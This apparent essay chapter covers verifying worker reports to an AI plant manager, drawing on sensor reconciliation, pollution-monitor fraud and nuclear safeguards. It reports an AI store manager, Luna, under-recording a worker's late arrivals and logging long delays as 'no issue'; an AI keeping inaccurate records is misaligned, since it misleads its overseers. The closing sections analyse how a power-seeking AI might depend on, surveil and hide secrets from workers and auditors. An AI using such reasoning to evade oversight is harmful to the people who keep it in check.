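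Signing can also fail. In September 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for its signed pictures after a user found that one of its cameras, in multiple-exposure mode, could sign an image it hadn't taken. For a small plant, a fixed camera that sends signed pictures straight to the AI would be safer than workers' own phones, but someone has to mount it and keep it pointed at the tank.

### Cameras in Indian schools

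Esther Duflo, one of the researchers behind the Gujarat audit trial, also tested photographs as a check on attendance. In *Incentives Work* (2012), she, Rema Hanna and Stephen Ryan studied single-teacher village schools run by the charity Seva Mandir in Rajasthan. They gave cameras with tamper-proof date and time stamps to teachers in about half of some 120 schools, chosen at random. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted as attended only if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and showed enough children.

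The researchers also made unannounced visits about once a month, so they could measure absence without relying on the photographs. Teachers were absent on 42 per cent of visits to the ordinary schools and 21 per cent of visits to the schools with cameras. Pupils' test scores rose by 0.17 standard deviations.

But the teachers with cameras were also paid differently. Teachers in the ordinary schools earned 1,000 rupees a month and were told they could lose their jobs for poor attendance. Those with cameras earned 500 rupees for up to ten days' attendance and another 50 for each further day. A teacher with a camera who came for 20 days earned the same 1,000 rupees, while one who came for 15 earned 750.

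The researchers could use the pay rule to separate the effect of money from the effect of the camera. A teacher who had missed most of a month could no longer reach the eleventh day, so he would earn nothing more by coming in until the next month. Such teachers came more often once the new month started, although the camera was the same. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan concluded that teachers responded strongly to the money. An AI therefore can't learn from the trial what it would gain by installing cameras and leaving pay alone.

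Photographs were also a good way to check attendance, because it is visible and a teacher could not easily fake a room full of children twice a day. They can't show whether he taught the children well. In a steel plant, photographs could confirm that two people were at the furnace at the start and end of a shift, but not that they checked the oil in between.

*Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse* (2008), by Abhijit Banerjee, Duflo and Rachel Glennerster, describes how managers in the same part of Rajasthan ignored the evidence from another scheme. Nurses at public health centres recorded their attendance with machines that stamped the date and time, and the government was supposed to cut the pay of those who were often absent. Attendance improved at first, but the health administration excused nurses from more and more days, and after 16 months the scheme no longer made any difference.

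### The late worker at Andon Market

Luna, the AI agent that manages Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, made a similar mistake without any pressure from its superiors. The shop has security cameras and records when workers clock in. Luna could have learned from these alone that the worker it eventually recommended dismissing had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

According to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*, the worker once told Luna to expect them at 10:45. Luna replied that this was no problem because the shop was always quiet at that hour, and the worker clocked in at 11:08. On a Sunday when the worker was alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late. A Japanese summary on TechFeed reports that Luna formally recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

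Luna had lost track of an attendance policy under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning. The policy was part of an employee handbook that "disappeared" from Luna's memory, according to an Andon Labs blog post quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). A better memory would not have fixed the policy's other weakness, which was that it counted only unexcused late arrivals and Luna was excusing the late arrivals.

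After Andon Labs prompted it to find the handbook, Luna first proposed only a verbal warning, noting that there was no earlier formal step on file. It recommended dismissal only after a member of staff said that several conversations about the lateness had already taken place offline and asked it to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* reports that co-founder Lukas Petersson admitted this was a leading question. Luna had overlooked months of its own records, then changed its recommendation partly because of conversations it could not check.

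Luna could act on a picture when the problem was obvious and immediate. When the same worker left the shop mid-shift, Luna told them to stop and come back. It then noted that the front-door camera showed the shop empty with the "open" sign lit, and reported a significant performance issue. Noticing that single image was easier than counting late arrivals over weeks, each with a plausible excuse.

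Reports differ on which model was running. The Next Web named Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Andon Labs wrote in its announcement, reproduced in NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store*, that Luna "was running Claude Opus 4.8 at the time". Shop Association names Sonnet 4.6 in an account of the shop's opening in April, so Andon Labs probably changed the model later.

A newer model did not solve the problem. *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that in July, when Luna was running on Claude Fable 5, a worker who had said they would be half an hour late opened the shop 91 minutes late, and Luna logged this as "no issue". Workers can learn from such leniency. One told Pirate Wires, in *the first human fired by ai* (2026), that it was the easiest job he had ever had and that his boss was "a damn near non-entity".

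According to TechFeed, Andon Labs replayed the dismissal decision three times on each of seven models, and four of the models recommended dismissal every time. The replay gave the models the evidence at the start, so it did not test whether they would have looked for it.

Ordinary software could have counted the late arrivals by comparing each clock-in with the rota. It could have alerted Luna at the third one, whether or not Luna had excused the earlier ones. The worker was on time for only six of the 23 shifts, so the alert would have come by the ninth shift.

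## What can independent sensors confirm?

Scales, power meters and thermometers directly measure things that photographs don't show, such as the weight of a basket of parts or how much heat went into the steel in a furnace. The laws of physics link these readings. Steel that enters the plant must either leave it or still be there, and the heat in a glowing part must have come from the furnace. A false figure for one quantity will therefore often conflict with true figures for the others.

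### Missing steel

Suppose the plant takes in 1,000 kg of steel in a week, and workers report 880 kg of finished parts and 60 kg of scrap, leaving 60 kg missing. Before the AI suspects anyone, it needs to know how large a gap honest weighing can produce. If each of the three weights has an independent error with a standard deviation of 15 kg, the gap has a standard deviation of √(15² + 15² + 15²), or 26 kg. The missing 60 kg is 2.3 standard deviations from zero. Honest errors would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one week in 48.

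There may be an innocent explanation. Some parts may still have been in the furnace when the workers did the weighing, so a proper balance also includes the stock at the start and end of the week. Steel also loses a little weight in a furnace as its surface oxidizes and flakes off.

If the AI investigates every gap larger than 51 kg, it will investigate 5 per cent of weeks with honest reports. It will notice a real loss of 60 kg about 64 per cent of the time and a loss of 30 kg only about 21 per cent of the time. A thief who takes 10 kg a week is very hard to detect in any single week. After a year he has taken 520 kg, but the standard deviation of the total gap has grown to only 187 kg, so the loss is 2.8 standard deviations. But a scale that reads 1 per cent too high for incoming steel would produce the same pattern.

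### Data reconciliation

Engineers have a standard method for correcting measurements that don't balance, called data reconciliation. It finds the smallest set of corrections that makes every balance hold, and allows larger corrections to less accurate measurements. Let y be the list of measured values, x the corrected values, Σ the table of the measurements' variances, and A a table that describes the balances. The method chooses x to

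minimise (y − x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − x) subject to Ax = 0.

If the errors are independent, the expression to minimise is the sum of the squared corrections, each divided by the variance of that measurement. In the steel plant, A is (1, −1, −1), so Ax = 0 means that incoming steel minus parts minus scrap equals zero. With a single balance, each figure moves by a share of the gap equal to its share of the total variance. The three variances are equal here, so each figure moves by 20 kg, giving 980 kg of steel, 900 kg of parts and 80 kg of scrap. *Deconstructing Principal Component Analysis Using a Data Reconciliation Perspective* (2015) explains that these are the most likely true values if the errors are normally distributed.

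The result depends on how accurate the AI thinks each figure is. If the scale for incoming steel had a standard deviation of 5 kg and the scrap figure were a rough estimate with a standard deviation of 30 kg, the corrected values would be 999, 892 and 107 kg, and the gap would be only 1.8 standard deviations from zero.

Reconciliation shows that something is probably wrong, but it spreads the correction over all three figures, including the true ones. Engineers can also score each measurement by dividing its correction by that correction's expected standard deviation. With only one balance equation, all three figures get the same score (2.3 in the original example), so someone has to weigh something again to find out which is wrong.

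Now suppose a worker has stolen the missing 60 kg and reports 120 kg of scrap to hide it. The figures balance perfectly and no test will object. If the AI then has a scale put under the scrap bin and it shows 60 kg, the two scrap figures contradict each other. With a standard deviation of 15 kg for every measurement, the scores are:

| Measurement | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Steel coming in | 1,000 kg | 1.3 |
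| Finished parts | 880 kg | 1.3 |
| Scrap, as the worker reported it | 120 kg | 2.1 |
| Scrap, on the new scale | 60 kg | 3.1 |

The new scale's reading is true, but it gets the highest score because the test is designed to find a single error. One faulty scale would explain everything, whereas a false scrap report would still leave 60 kg of steel missing. In fact two things are wrong, the theft and the scrap report that covers it. An AI that automatically discarded the measurement with the highest score would lose its only evidence. It should first check the new scale with a known weight.

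### Lies that balance

Balance checks cannot reveal errors that satisfy every balance. If the errors in the figures are e, and Ae = 0, then A(y + e) = Ay, so the gap is the same as it would be without them. For example, a worker who steals 50 kg from a 1,000 kg delivery of steel can log 950 kg, and every later measurement of the steel will agree with his entry.

Redundancy means having more measurements than the AI needs to work out the state of the process, so that they can be checked against one another. Among the figures for steel, parts and scrap, one is redundant because any two determine the third. A consistent lie is still possible with extra sensors, but the liar has to change more figures at once and may be unable to change some of them.

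The cheapest extra measurements may already exist outside the plant. The supplier's invoice gives the weight of the delivery, and the dealer who buys the scrap pays by weight. The thief needs to overstate the scrap, but the dealer would gain by understating it, so they are unlikely to report the same false weight unless they collude. Customers count the parts they receive and will complain if any are missing.

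### What the heat shows

Energy balances work in the same way. Heating a kilogram of steel to 850°C takes roughly 0.16 kilowatt-hours (kWh), so a 250 kg load takes about 40 kWh. If an electric furnace also uses 10 kilowatts to stay hot, its power meter should show about 240 kWh over an eight-hour shift with four loads. If a worker reports four loads and the meter shows 200 kWh, he may have heated only three. The electricity company's meter can provide a further check if the plant's other equipment uses a fairly steady amount.

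When the load goes into the oil, it gives up most of that heat. This would warm 3,000 litres of oil by roughly 27°C, and half a load would warm it by about half as much. A thermometer in the oil therefore shows when each load arrived and roughly how large it was.

Furnace and oil temperatures can also help reveal a jam that a worker left out of the log. The furnace temperature drops when someone opens the door, and the oil temperature rises when the steel goes in. Both thermometers respond late, but if the delays are consistent, an extra half minute between the two changes should stand out. A switch on the furnace door would give a more exact starting time.

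Some faults are too small for an energy balance to detect. If the furnace probe reads 20°C too high, the steel gets about 1 kWh less heat than the 40 kWh it should. Ordinary changes in the furnace's heat losses would hide that, so the AI would need a second thermometer. Water in the oil is even harder to detect this way. A tank with 0.1% water contains only 3 litres of it, which would have no noticeable effect on either balance, so the AI would need a moisture sensor or a laboratory test.

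A hardness tester can send its results straight to the AI, so the worker has no number to copy or change. If he reports 40 tests and the machine recorded 25, at least one of those counts is wrong. But the results can't confirm which part he tested.

### Three estimates for each oil well

Oil companies use data reconciliation to work out how much each well contributes to a shared pipeline. *Flow Fusion* (Sjulstad, Monteiro and Grimstad, 2024) describes a system for a field off Norway where every well has three estimates of its flow, one from a physical meter, one from a simulation of the well, and one from a machine-learning model trained on production data.

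In spring 2021 the simulation of one well repeatedly showed no flow, although the well was open and producing. With all three estimates included, the false zeros lowered the reconciled figure, and the test flagged the two good estimates as well as the bad one. The system needed additional rules to identify the simulation's estimate as the wrong one and remove it.

In November 2022 all three estimates for another well sometimes failed the test together, and the engineers could not tell from the additional rules which was at fault. On one day the simulation scored 8.7, the machine-learning model 5.1 and the meter 4.1. The engineers knew only in hindsight that the simulation was at fault. The highest score was a better guide here than in the scrap example, probably because there was only one fault.

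The test can also react too slowly. In January 2023, the machine-learning model gave poor estimates when a well began operating in a range that was rare in the model's training data. The test caught the error on one day but missed it on the days before and after, because the engineers had set strict limits to avoid false alarms.

The system's own developers selected these few examples, and Sjulstad and colleagues say nobody has yet shown statistically how much the error detection improves the final figures. The examples show that a plant with three estimates of each quantity may still need an engineer to work out which one is wrong.

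### When Chinese air monitors went online

Even when a sensor is accurate, the AI can receive a false reading if a person copies down the number and sends it. Chinese cities had instruments for measuring air pollution long before the central government could rely on the readings. Local environmental bureaus collected the readings and submitted them without outside validation, and local officials' promotion depended partly on meeting their targets. The bureaus could leave out the most polluted hours or report a lower number.

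The government then connected the monitors to a national network in stages, mostly between 2012 and 2014. The network sent readings to the central government in real time and raised an alert if readings from neighbouring stations conflicted. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2019) compared the figures from 654 stations in 123 cities just before and after each city joined the network. It looked mainly at PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across.

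Reported PM10 jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic metre after automation, which was 35 per cent of the post-automation average. The instruments and the method for measuring PM10 had not changed. Neither satellite measurements nor monitors at US consulates in five cities showed a jump at the same time. The air had probably been just as dirty before automation.

The details also point to deliberate under-reporting. PM10 determined the official pollution index more than 90 per cent of the time, so officials had less reason to falsify other pollutants. Reported nitrogen dioxide rose by only 6 per cent, and sulphur dioxide showed no significant change. The standard deviation of the monthly PM10 figures rose by about 42 per cent, which fits the tendency of invented numbers to vary too little. Of the 74 cities that Greenstone and colleagues could study individually, 33 showed a statistically significant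 jump. Poorer cities and more polluted ones tended to have under-reported more.

Automation came with a stricter rule about missing data, which raised the minimum for a daily average from 12 hours of readings to 20. Suppose pollution is 60 for half the day and 140 for the other half, for a true average of 100. Under the old rule, an official could drop the 12 dirtiest hours and report 60, but the new rule lets him drop only four, so he has to report at least 92. Greenstone and colleagues found that the stricter rule could not by itself explain the jump in reported pollution. An AI should still copy the rule, because a worker who can't change a sensor's readings may be able to switch it off when its readings would count against them.

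The Chinese experience suggests connecting the steel plant's existing instruments to the AI. A cable from the furnace controller, for example, would stop workers from inventing temperatures.

### Interfering with the sensor

False readings continued in China after it automated its air monitoring. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) reports that a common trick was to spray water near the monitors, which cleaned only the air around them. Officials in Xi'an blocked the samplers. InforMEA, a database of environmental law, summarises a case in which a court convicted five people of falsifying readings by obstructing samplers. The court treated this as disrupting a computer system.

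In 2016 the central government took over the monitoring stations from the cities and hired six private companies by tender to run them. It paid the companies itself and spread each company's stations across distant provinces so that the company would be less likely to grow close to local officials. The design closely resembles the reform that made auditors in Gujarat more truthful.

A city could not pay its monitoring company for running the stations, but it could still influence the company by offering it other work. According to Fisman and colleagues, the chance that a city had given such a contract to its own monitoring company rose by 16.6 percentage points, from a base of 12.5 per cent. After these deals, the stations' pollution readings fell, but satellite measurements stayed the same. A rough calculation suggests that collusion undid 65 to 130 per cent of the reform's improvement in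 the cities concerned, which at the upper end would mean the readings were worse than before the reform.

This evidence is indirect because it rests on the timing of contracts and on satellite measurements, which are less precise than those on the ground. However, the increase in contracts came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted, which fits the suspected motive. Turiel and Kaufmann's *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China* (2021) also found statistically significant differences between official monitors and those at US diplomatic posts in five cities between 2015 and 2017, after automation. An AI that hires an outside firm to maintain its sensors should therefore find out whether the firm also does business with the plant's foreman.

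Interference with sensors can continue for years if the people who maintain them take part. *Former Berkshire Power Technician Sentenced for Conspiring to Tamper with Air Pollution Monitors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2017) describes how a power plant technician altered the emission monitors from 2008 to 2011 on the orders of senior managers. At first he lowered the readings by a constant amount, which set off no alarms. A manager told him to remove the adjustment before the independent audits in 2009 and 2010, and he restored it afterwards, so the auditors presumably found monitors that worked correctly.

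The managers had commercial motives. *Western Massachusetts Power Plant Owner and Management Companies Sentenced for Tampering and False Reporting* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2017) says that with honest readings, the plant would have had to produce less power or shut down for repairs. The companies agreed to pay more than $7 million in fines and other payments.

Tampering with automated monitors is common enough in China that authorities keep changing the law to deal with it. Enviliance's *China's MEE announces violations on false reporting of automated monitoring data* reports that officials handled 270 such cases in 2021 up to October, with fines of more than 49 million yuan. New rules that took effect in March 2026 cover more pollutants and make clear that both companies and their staff can be criminally liable, according to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's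 *SPC, SPP amend judicial interpretation on handling criminal cases of environmental pollution* (2026). The reported cases include only tampering that was caught, so they can't show how many monitors give false readings.

Remote measurements can help decide where to send inspectors. Caixin's *China Uses Satellites and AI to Ramp Up Pollution Crackdown* (2026) reports that China's environment ministry recorded nearly 40 per cent fewer on-site checks in 2025 but a higher rate of detected problems. Officials credited satellites and AI. Targeting suspicious sites would raise that rate even if inspectors missed many violations elsewhere, so an AI that chooses its audits this way should still choose some at random.

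### Drift and remote calibration

Sensors also go wrong when nobody touches them. Thermocouples age in the heat, and dirt builds up on scales. Sjulstad and colleagues point out that some bias often remains even after calibration. Comparing two sensors reveals drift only if they drift by different amounts. Two thermocouples bought on the same day could both read 15°C too high three months later. The AI could have workers replace them at different times, so that one is always fairly new.

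Oceanographers can rarely visit the thousands of Argo floats that travel with ocean currents and measure the temperature and salinity of the water as they rise and sink. The salinity sensors on many floats have drifted out of calibration, making the sea appear saltier than it was. Scientists detect and correct much of this error by comparing each float's readings with those of its neighbours and with measurements from ships. The method depends on deep water changing slowly and on some ships carrying well-calibrated instruments.

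Ordinary calibration requires someone to bring a reference to the sensor, and a worker can report a calibration he never did. In remote calibration, the device has its own reference and the AI decides when to use it. Some thermocouples, for example, contain a small capsule of pure metal. As the furnace heats up, the capsule's temperature stops rising while the metal melts. Pure aluminium melts at 660°C, so if the AI sees the pause at 675°C, the probe is reading 15°C too high at that point. The AI gets this check every time the furnace warms up from cold, though the error at 850°C may be somewhat different.

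A motor could similarly lower a known weight onto the scrap scale at random times, which would be much harder to prepare for than a yearly audit. Such a test might have exposed the constant adjustment at the Massachusetts power plant, unless the technician could tell when one was running and remove the adjustment in time.

A correctly calibrated sensor can still measure the wrong thing. If the scrap bin leans against a wall, the wall carries some of the weight and the scale reads low. A thermocouple beside the furnace door may be cooler than the steel in the middle. The installer decides the placement, and remote calibration won't reveal a poor choice. The AI could ask for a photograph of the installation to check the bin. For the furnace, it could pay someone to put several temporary probes among the parts and compare their readings with those of the permanent one.

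Sealed devices protect against tampering. A tamper-evident seal breaks or changes visibly when someone opens the case, though it doesn't keep anyone out. Someone has to inspect the seal unless it reports the change electronically. A sensor in a sealed case can also sign its readings, as some cameras sign their images, so that nobody can alter them undetected on the way to the AI. Neither measure protects what is outside the case. If a worker sprays water near an air monitor or lifts steel off a scale, the sensor will still sign the misleading reading.

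When a sealed sensor fails, someone has to open or replace it, which gives a hostile worker a chance to tamper with it. He can create that chance himself by breaking the sensor. The AI could have one person do the repair and another test the sensor with a known weight or temperature. Where possible, it could also keep the old sensor running beside the new one for a few days. If sensors often fail just before soft parts appear, or always on the same person's shift, the AI has a reason to investigate, though an overheating furnace could damage both the parts and the sensors.

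### How nuclear inspectors combine these methods

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. It faces much the same problem as the AI, since it depends on records from plant operators who might be helping to hide a diversion. Its inspectors begin with a mass balance for each part of a plant:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

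The result is rarely exactly zero, so the inspectors work out how large a gap measurement error could explain. They check the operator's figures against their own measurements. When material stays in storage, they can seal the containers and point cameras at them. If the seals are intact and the cameras show that nobody opened the store, the inspectors have less need to remeasure everything. They verified about 27,900 seals in 2021. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

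The methods make up for one another's weaknesses. A seal can protect against removals too small to show up in the balance, and the balance may expose a large theft by someone who got past the seal. Inspectors can check during visits that the seals and cameras still work.

Large plants that process plutonium as liquid or powder are the hardest to check, because operators can't count it like sealed fuel rods. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a country might need for a first bomb. Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg a year, and its yearly balance has a standard deviation of 1 per cent of that, or 80 kg. A loss of 8 kg would be a tenth of a standard deviation. The physicist Marvin Miller argued that the IAEA could not meet its own detection goals at such plants. About fifteen years later, *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded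 against diversion?* revisited his argument.

More frequent balances help detect sudden thefts. The same plant would handle about 667 kg in a month, so a 1 per cent error would be 6.7 kg. A loss of 8 kg would then be 1.2 standard deviations, which is still weak evidence but much stronger than the tenth of a standard deviation in a yearly balance. A thief who took two thirds of a kilogram each month would still go undetected. *Data*, a discussion of Japan's plutonium accounts for 2004 by the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, a group critical of nuclear power, points out that yearly gaps can each be smaller than a significant quantity but add up to more than one.

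Even when the gap is too large to be random measurement error, the balance doesn't show who took the material or why. Finding the person responsible isn't one of the IAEA's objectives, but an AI trying to stop a thief or repair a faulty scale has to identify which person or scale caused the gap.

The IAEA also needs physical access. In a July letter, the IAEA (2025) reminded Iran that it aims to detect the diversion of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. By then, attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June had led to a complete suspension of inspections, according to a September statement by the IAEA's Director General. In November, the IAEA said its inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but full inspections had not resumed. When a steel plant's sensors send no data for a week, the AI likewise has to wait for someone to let a technician in, and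 it should have the stock weighed again before relying on the old balance.

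## Would misreporting stop an AI that was seeking power?

When its sensors stop sending data, the steel plant's AI can halt production and wait for a technician. An AI that was trying to gain power nobody had given it might lose more by waiting, and it would probably need far more workers. Some writers think this dependence on workers would hold such an AI back. Others think it would hinder the AI only slightly, and only until robots could do the work.

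### Workers who can refuse

Borretti argues in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* that ordinary people limit what the powerful can do because the powerful need their work. Factory workers can sabotage machines, truck drivers can strike, and police can stand back while a protest topples a government. Services make up about 80 per cent of the French economy, but workers in the other 20 per cent can still paralyse the country by striking.

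In Borretti's formula, a group has power if its members can coordinate and can either use violence or withhold work. Medieval peasants grew all the food, but they were poor, illiterate and scattered, so they couldn't use their leverage.

A worker can withhold work secretly by filing a false report. Unlike a striker, who gives up his wages and has to act openly, a worker who writes "oil normal" about a contaminated tank still gets paid and can claim that he missed the crackle. He can also act alone, though he can then spoil only the work that passes through his hands.

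Borretti is pessimistic because he expects AI to take over the factories, the trucks and the fighting, which would leave people with nothing to withhold. His argument supports the idea that workers can restrain an AI only as long as it needs them.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, debates the question with Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee accepts that an AI could one day run a society in which people wear cameras and get exact instructions through earpieces, but he doubts that people would "put up with that".

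He also thinks the AI would need tens of millions of people, because so many jobs are in awkward and distant places. Someone has to climb the telephone pole, and someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile when the machine there needs repair. Such a worker may be the only witness, so the AI would have nobody else to ask.

Lee's other concern is tacit knowledge. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. But if people carry out the trials, the AI can learn from an error only if someone reports it correctly.

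### Hands more than heads

The case that dependence on people is a weak limit begins with how much an AI could gain from them, even if they serve it badly. Forethought expects workers to wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that AI can watch what they do and advise them as they work. It guesses that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold, and builds up the figure from three parts:

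- The best workers in a firm are 1.5 to 2 times as productive as the average.
- The best firms are about 3 times as productive as the average.
- Office workers who moved to manual jobs could double output again.

Multiplying these gains gives a factor of 9 to 12, though Forethought says it is very unsure of the size of each. Multiplying them also assumes that they are independent, but a firm may be one of the best partly because it has the best workers.

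The researcher Carl Shulman reaches a similar figure of five to ten times in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, mostly by supposing that workers everywhere could become as productive as those in rich countries. He imagines people being "more valuable for their hands than their heads". An untrained worker would wear a headset with a smartphone, and an AI would coach him through each movement.

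Shulman points out that factory workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to change, and only part of it working with their hands. He therefore expects large gains, because the AI could do the looking and deciding. But the AI would see through the worker's phone, which can't smell burnt oil or feel that a bolt is turning too easily. It would still depend on the worker to notice these signs and be willing to report them.

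One objection is that people can't learn manual skills from instructions alone. A worker needs practice to build muscle memory, and may never get enough if the AI keeps changing the process. The biology trial in which novices with language models rarely completed the core tasks somewhat supports this objection, although the models in that trial did not direct the work. Unskilled workers also report poorly, because they don't know how the job feels when it is going well. The objection applies less to experienced workers, whom the AI could leave to do the job their own way. Shulman expects virtual and augmented reality to help others practise.

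### How much error can production survive?

Suppose a product takes n steps, each step independently succeeds with probability p, and a single failure spoils the product. The share of good products, or yield, is then pⁿ.

| Number of steps | 95% success per step | 99% success per step | 99.9% success per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | Almost none | 0.7% | 61% |

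A process with a hundred steps that each succeed 99 per cent of the time gives only 37 per cent good output. Honest reports raise the yield if workers can redo a step that they know has failed. If workers notice and report 40 per cent of the failures, as an untrained observer might, the yield rises to 55 per cent. If they report 75 per cent, it rises to 78 per cent. Workers who kept quiet about every failure would therefore leave the AI with about a third fewer good products than it could expect from honest but untrained ones.

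With a final test, the AI can discard bad products without relying on anyone's log, as long as the testing machine sends its results straight to the AI and nobody can tamper with it. At a yield of 37 per cent, the plant has to start 2.7 products for every good one. If nearly all its products were good before, it could still make 3.7 times as many good ones by starting ten times as many products. But it would also need ten times the materials, which may be harder to find than workers.

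Testing earlier reduces wasted labour. Workers carry out 273 steps for each good product with one test at the end, but 181 with a test after every ten steps, because they stop working on spoiled products sooner. If they can repeat a failed group of ten steps on the same product, the figure falls to about 111.

Deliberate damage is harder to tolerate than accidental errors. If hostile workers carry out ten of the hundred steps and each of them spoils one product in five, the yield falls from 37 to about 4 per cent. But damage on that scale would also make them easier to detect, because the AI could assign workers to products at random and compare the final test results. If only one worker spoiled a fifth of the products he handled, their yield would be about 30 per cent instead of 37. The AI would have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the difference after testing roughly 700 of his products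 and 700 of other people's. A saboteur who spoiled only one product in a hundred would be almost impossible to detect, but he would do little more harm than ordinary clumsiness.

### Faults that take months to appear

A final test catches only defects that can be measured at the time. A hardened steel bracket has few ways to fail, and a machine can check its hardness within minutes. But if the plant also builds gearboxes, a worker could leave grit in a bearing and log it as clean, and the gearbox could run smoothly in the final test and fail six months later. If the worker did this regularly and the plant made 200 gearboxes a month, it would have made 1,200 by the time the first one failed.

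The delay also slows learning. If the AI changes how its workers harden brackets, it can see the result the same day and try something else the next, perhaps 250 times a year. If a change to the gearbox takes six months to evaluate, the AI can try only two changes in sequence each year. It can test several designs at once, but it then needs an accurate record of how each gearbox was built.

By the time a gearbox fails, the bearing may be in pieces and the worker who assembled it may have left, so the log may be the only evidence of how it was put together. A false entry about the brackets does limited damage because the hardness test will soon contradict it, but one about the gearbox could lead the AI to look for a flaw in the design. The V-2's engineers spent months on a similar problem with rockets that broke up in flight.

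The AI could run some gearboxes under heavy loads to make them fail sooner. If 2 per cent contain grit, a sample of 20 has a 33 per cent chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 100 has an 87 per cent chance. But heavy loads won't speed up every kind of failure, and gearboxes tested until they break can't be sold.

Lee argues in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* that some systems are too complex for even the cleverest planner to predict, so an AI would have to test its ideas in the real world, which is slow and prone to error. False reports would make this testing even slower. An AI could tolerate a great deal of lying if it needed only simple goods, but much less if it needed complicated machines to run for years.

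### What the workers know

Workers who don't know an AI's aims can't resist them. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons at a textile factory in Karur, in southern India. She had been told to wear a camera three times. She learned only from NPR's reporter that the recordings were for training robots to do her job. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said.

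In a comment under an earlier Understanding AI article, the article's author, evidently Lee, argues that a hostile AI could not keep a large weapons programme secret from its workforce, because people would work out what they were building and some of them would tell the government. Another commenter points out that workers in an automated warehouse already pick and pack items as a machine directs, and would not know if its purpose changed.

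Which of them is right probably depends on how much of the product each worker sees. Someone who hardens brackets all day may have no idea where they go, and so no reason to lie except to save effort or avoid blame, as any worker might. Someone who sees the finished machine may become suspicious, and could then do more to stop the AI by telling the authorities the truth than by lying to the AI. He could also ask a different AI whether his instructions made sense. Lee similarly thinks that people in general could turn to rival AI models for advice.

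### Lying alone and lying together

Workers who lie separately will often contradict one another, and the AI can treat much of what they say as noise. To mislead it consistently, they have to agree on a story and trust one another. If each member of a group has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing the lie, the chance of exposure is 23 per cent for a group of five and 64 per cent for a group of twenty.

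The AI's own secrets are just as hard to keep. If 1,000 workers know something incriminating and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of telling an outsider, the chance that they all keep quiet is below 1 per cent. People influence one another, so the real chance could be higher or lower.

Borretti expects surveillance to let the AI prevail. He suggests that people in the Soviet Union were literate and had fairly modern communications, but could not use their economic leverage because the state watched and censored every channel. The microphones in Forethought's forecast are meant to improve the work, but they would also pick up workers' conversations.

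The number of people an AI depends on also matters. Cotra guesses that today's AIs need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She warns that if that number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough. Willing helpers would have little reason to send the AI false reports, so its remaining problem would be their honest mistakes.

### Working for the money

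Most workers might never think of resisting. Yang (2026) reports in *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* that the company Micro1 has about 4,000 people in 71 countries filming themselves as they cook, clean or garden, to provide training data for robots. They send in more than 160,000 hours of video a month, or about 40 hours each. They do it for pay, although the robots may one day replace people who do such work for a living.

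Workers who cooperate can still provide poor information. The founder of Objectways, another company that buys such recordings, told Yang that only about half of what people submit is usable. An AI supervisor might manage with footage that is too poor for training a robot, but the figure suggests that a lot can go wrong even when people have good reason to do the job properly.

Honest mistakes could easily outnumber lies. Suppose 95 of 100 workers cooperate but get one report in fifty wrong, while the other five are hostile and lie in one report in ten. If all of them report equally often, there will be almost four honest mistakes for every lie. The lies may still do more harm, because a hostile worker can choose to lie when a false report matters most.

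### Cameras already in use

Cameras of the kind that Forethought imagines are already spreading, mainly because robot developers want to learn from human work. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that the start-up Memories.ai is using gig workers with cameras to collect first-person video, and says its customers include three leading AI laboratories. *Why workers helping train AI robots are worried about losing their jobs* (Dar) says some factory workers in India reportedly receive 250 to 350 rupees an hour to be recorded this way.

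These cameras could also be used to supervise people. The Indian Express' *Why workers that are helping teach AI robots their trade are worried* warns that employers could use them to track how fast people work and how long they are idle. Dar cites a report that some data companies offer factories a productivity analysis in return for access to their workers.

If an AI took charge of such a factory, some of the workers would already be used to wearing cameras. The AI would have less need to ask whether someone had visited the tank, and a worker would find it harder to claim a check he hadn't made. But the cameras in these reports record tasks so that robots can learn from them later, and none of the reports describes an AI directing workers during a task. The cameras also wouldn't reveal faults that can't be seen, such as a little water in the oil.

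### Secrecy and audits

An honest business can send parts to an outside laboratory, hire auditors and invite inspectors in, but an AI with something to hide has to consider what each of these outsiders might notice. The audit reform in Gujarat worked with help from independent engineering colleges and a regulator that could close a plant, and an AI running a secret project could hardly ask either for help.

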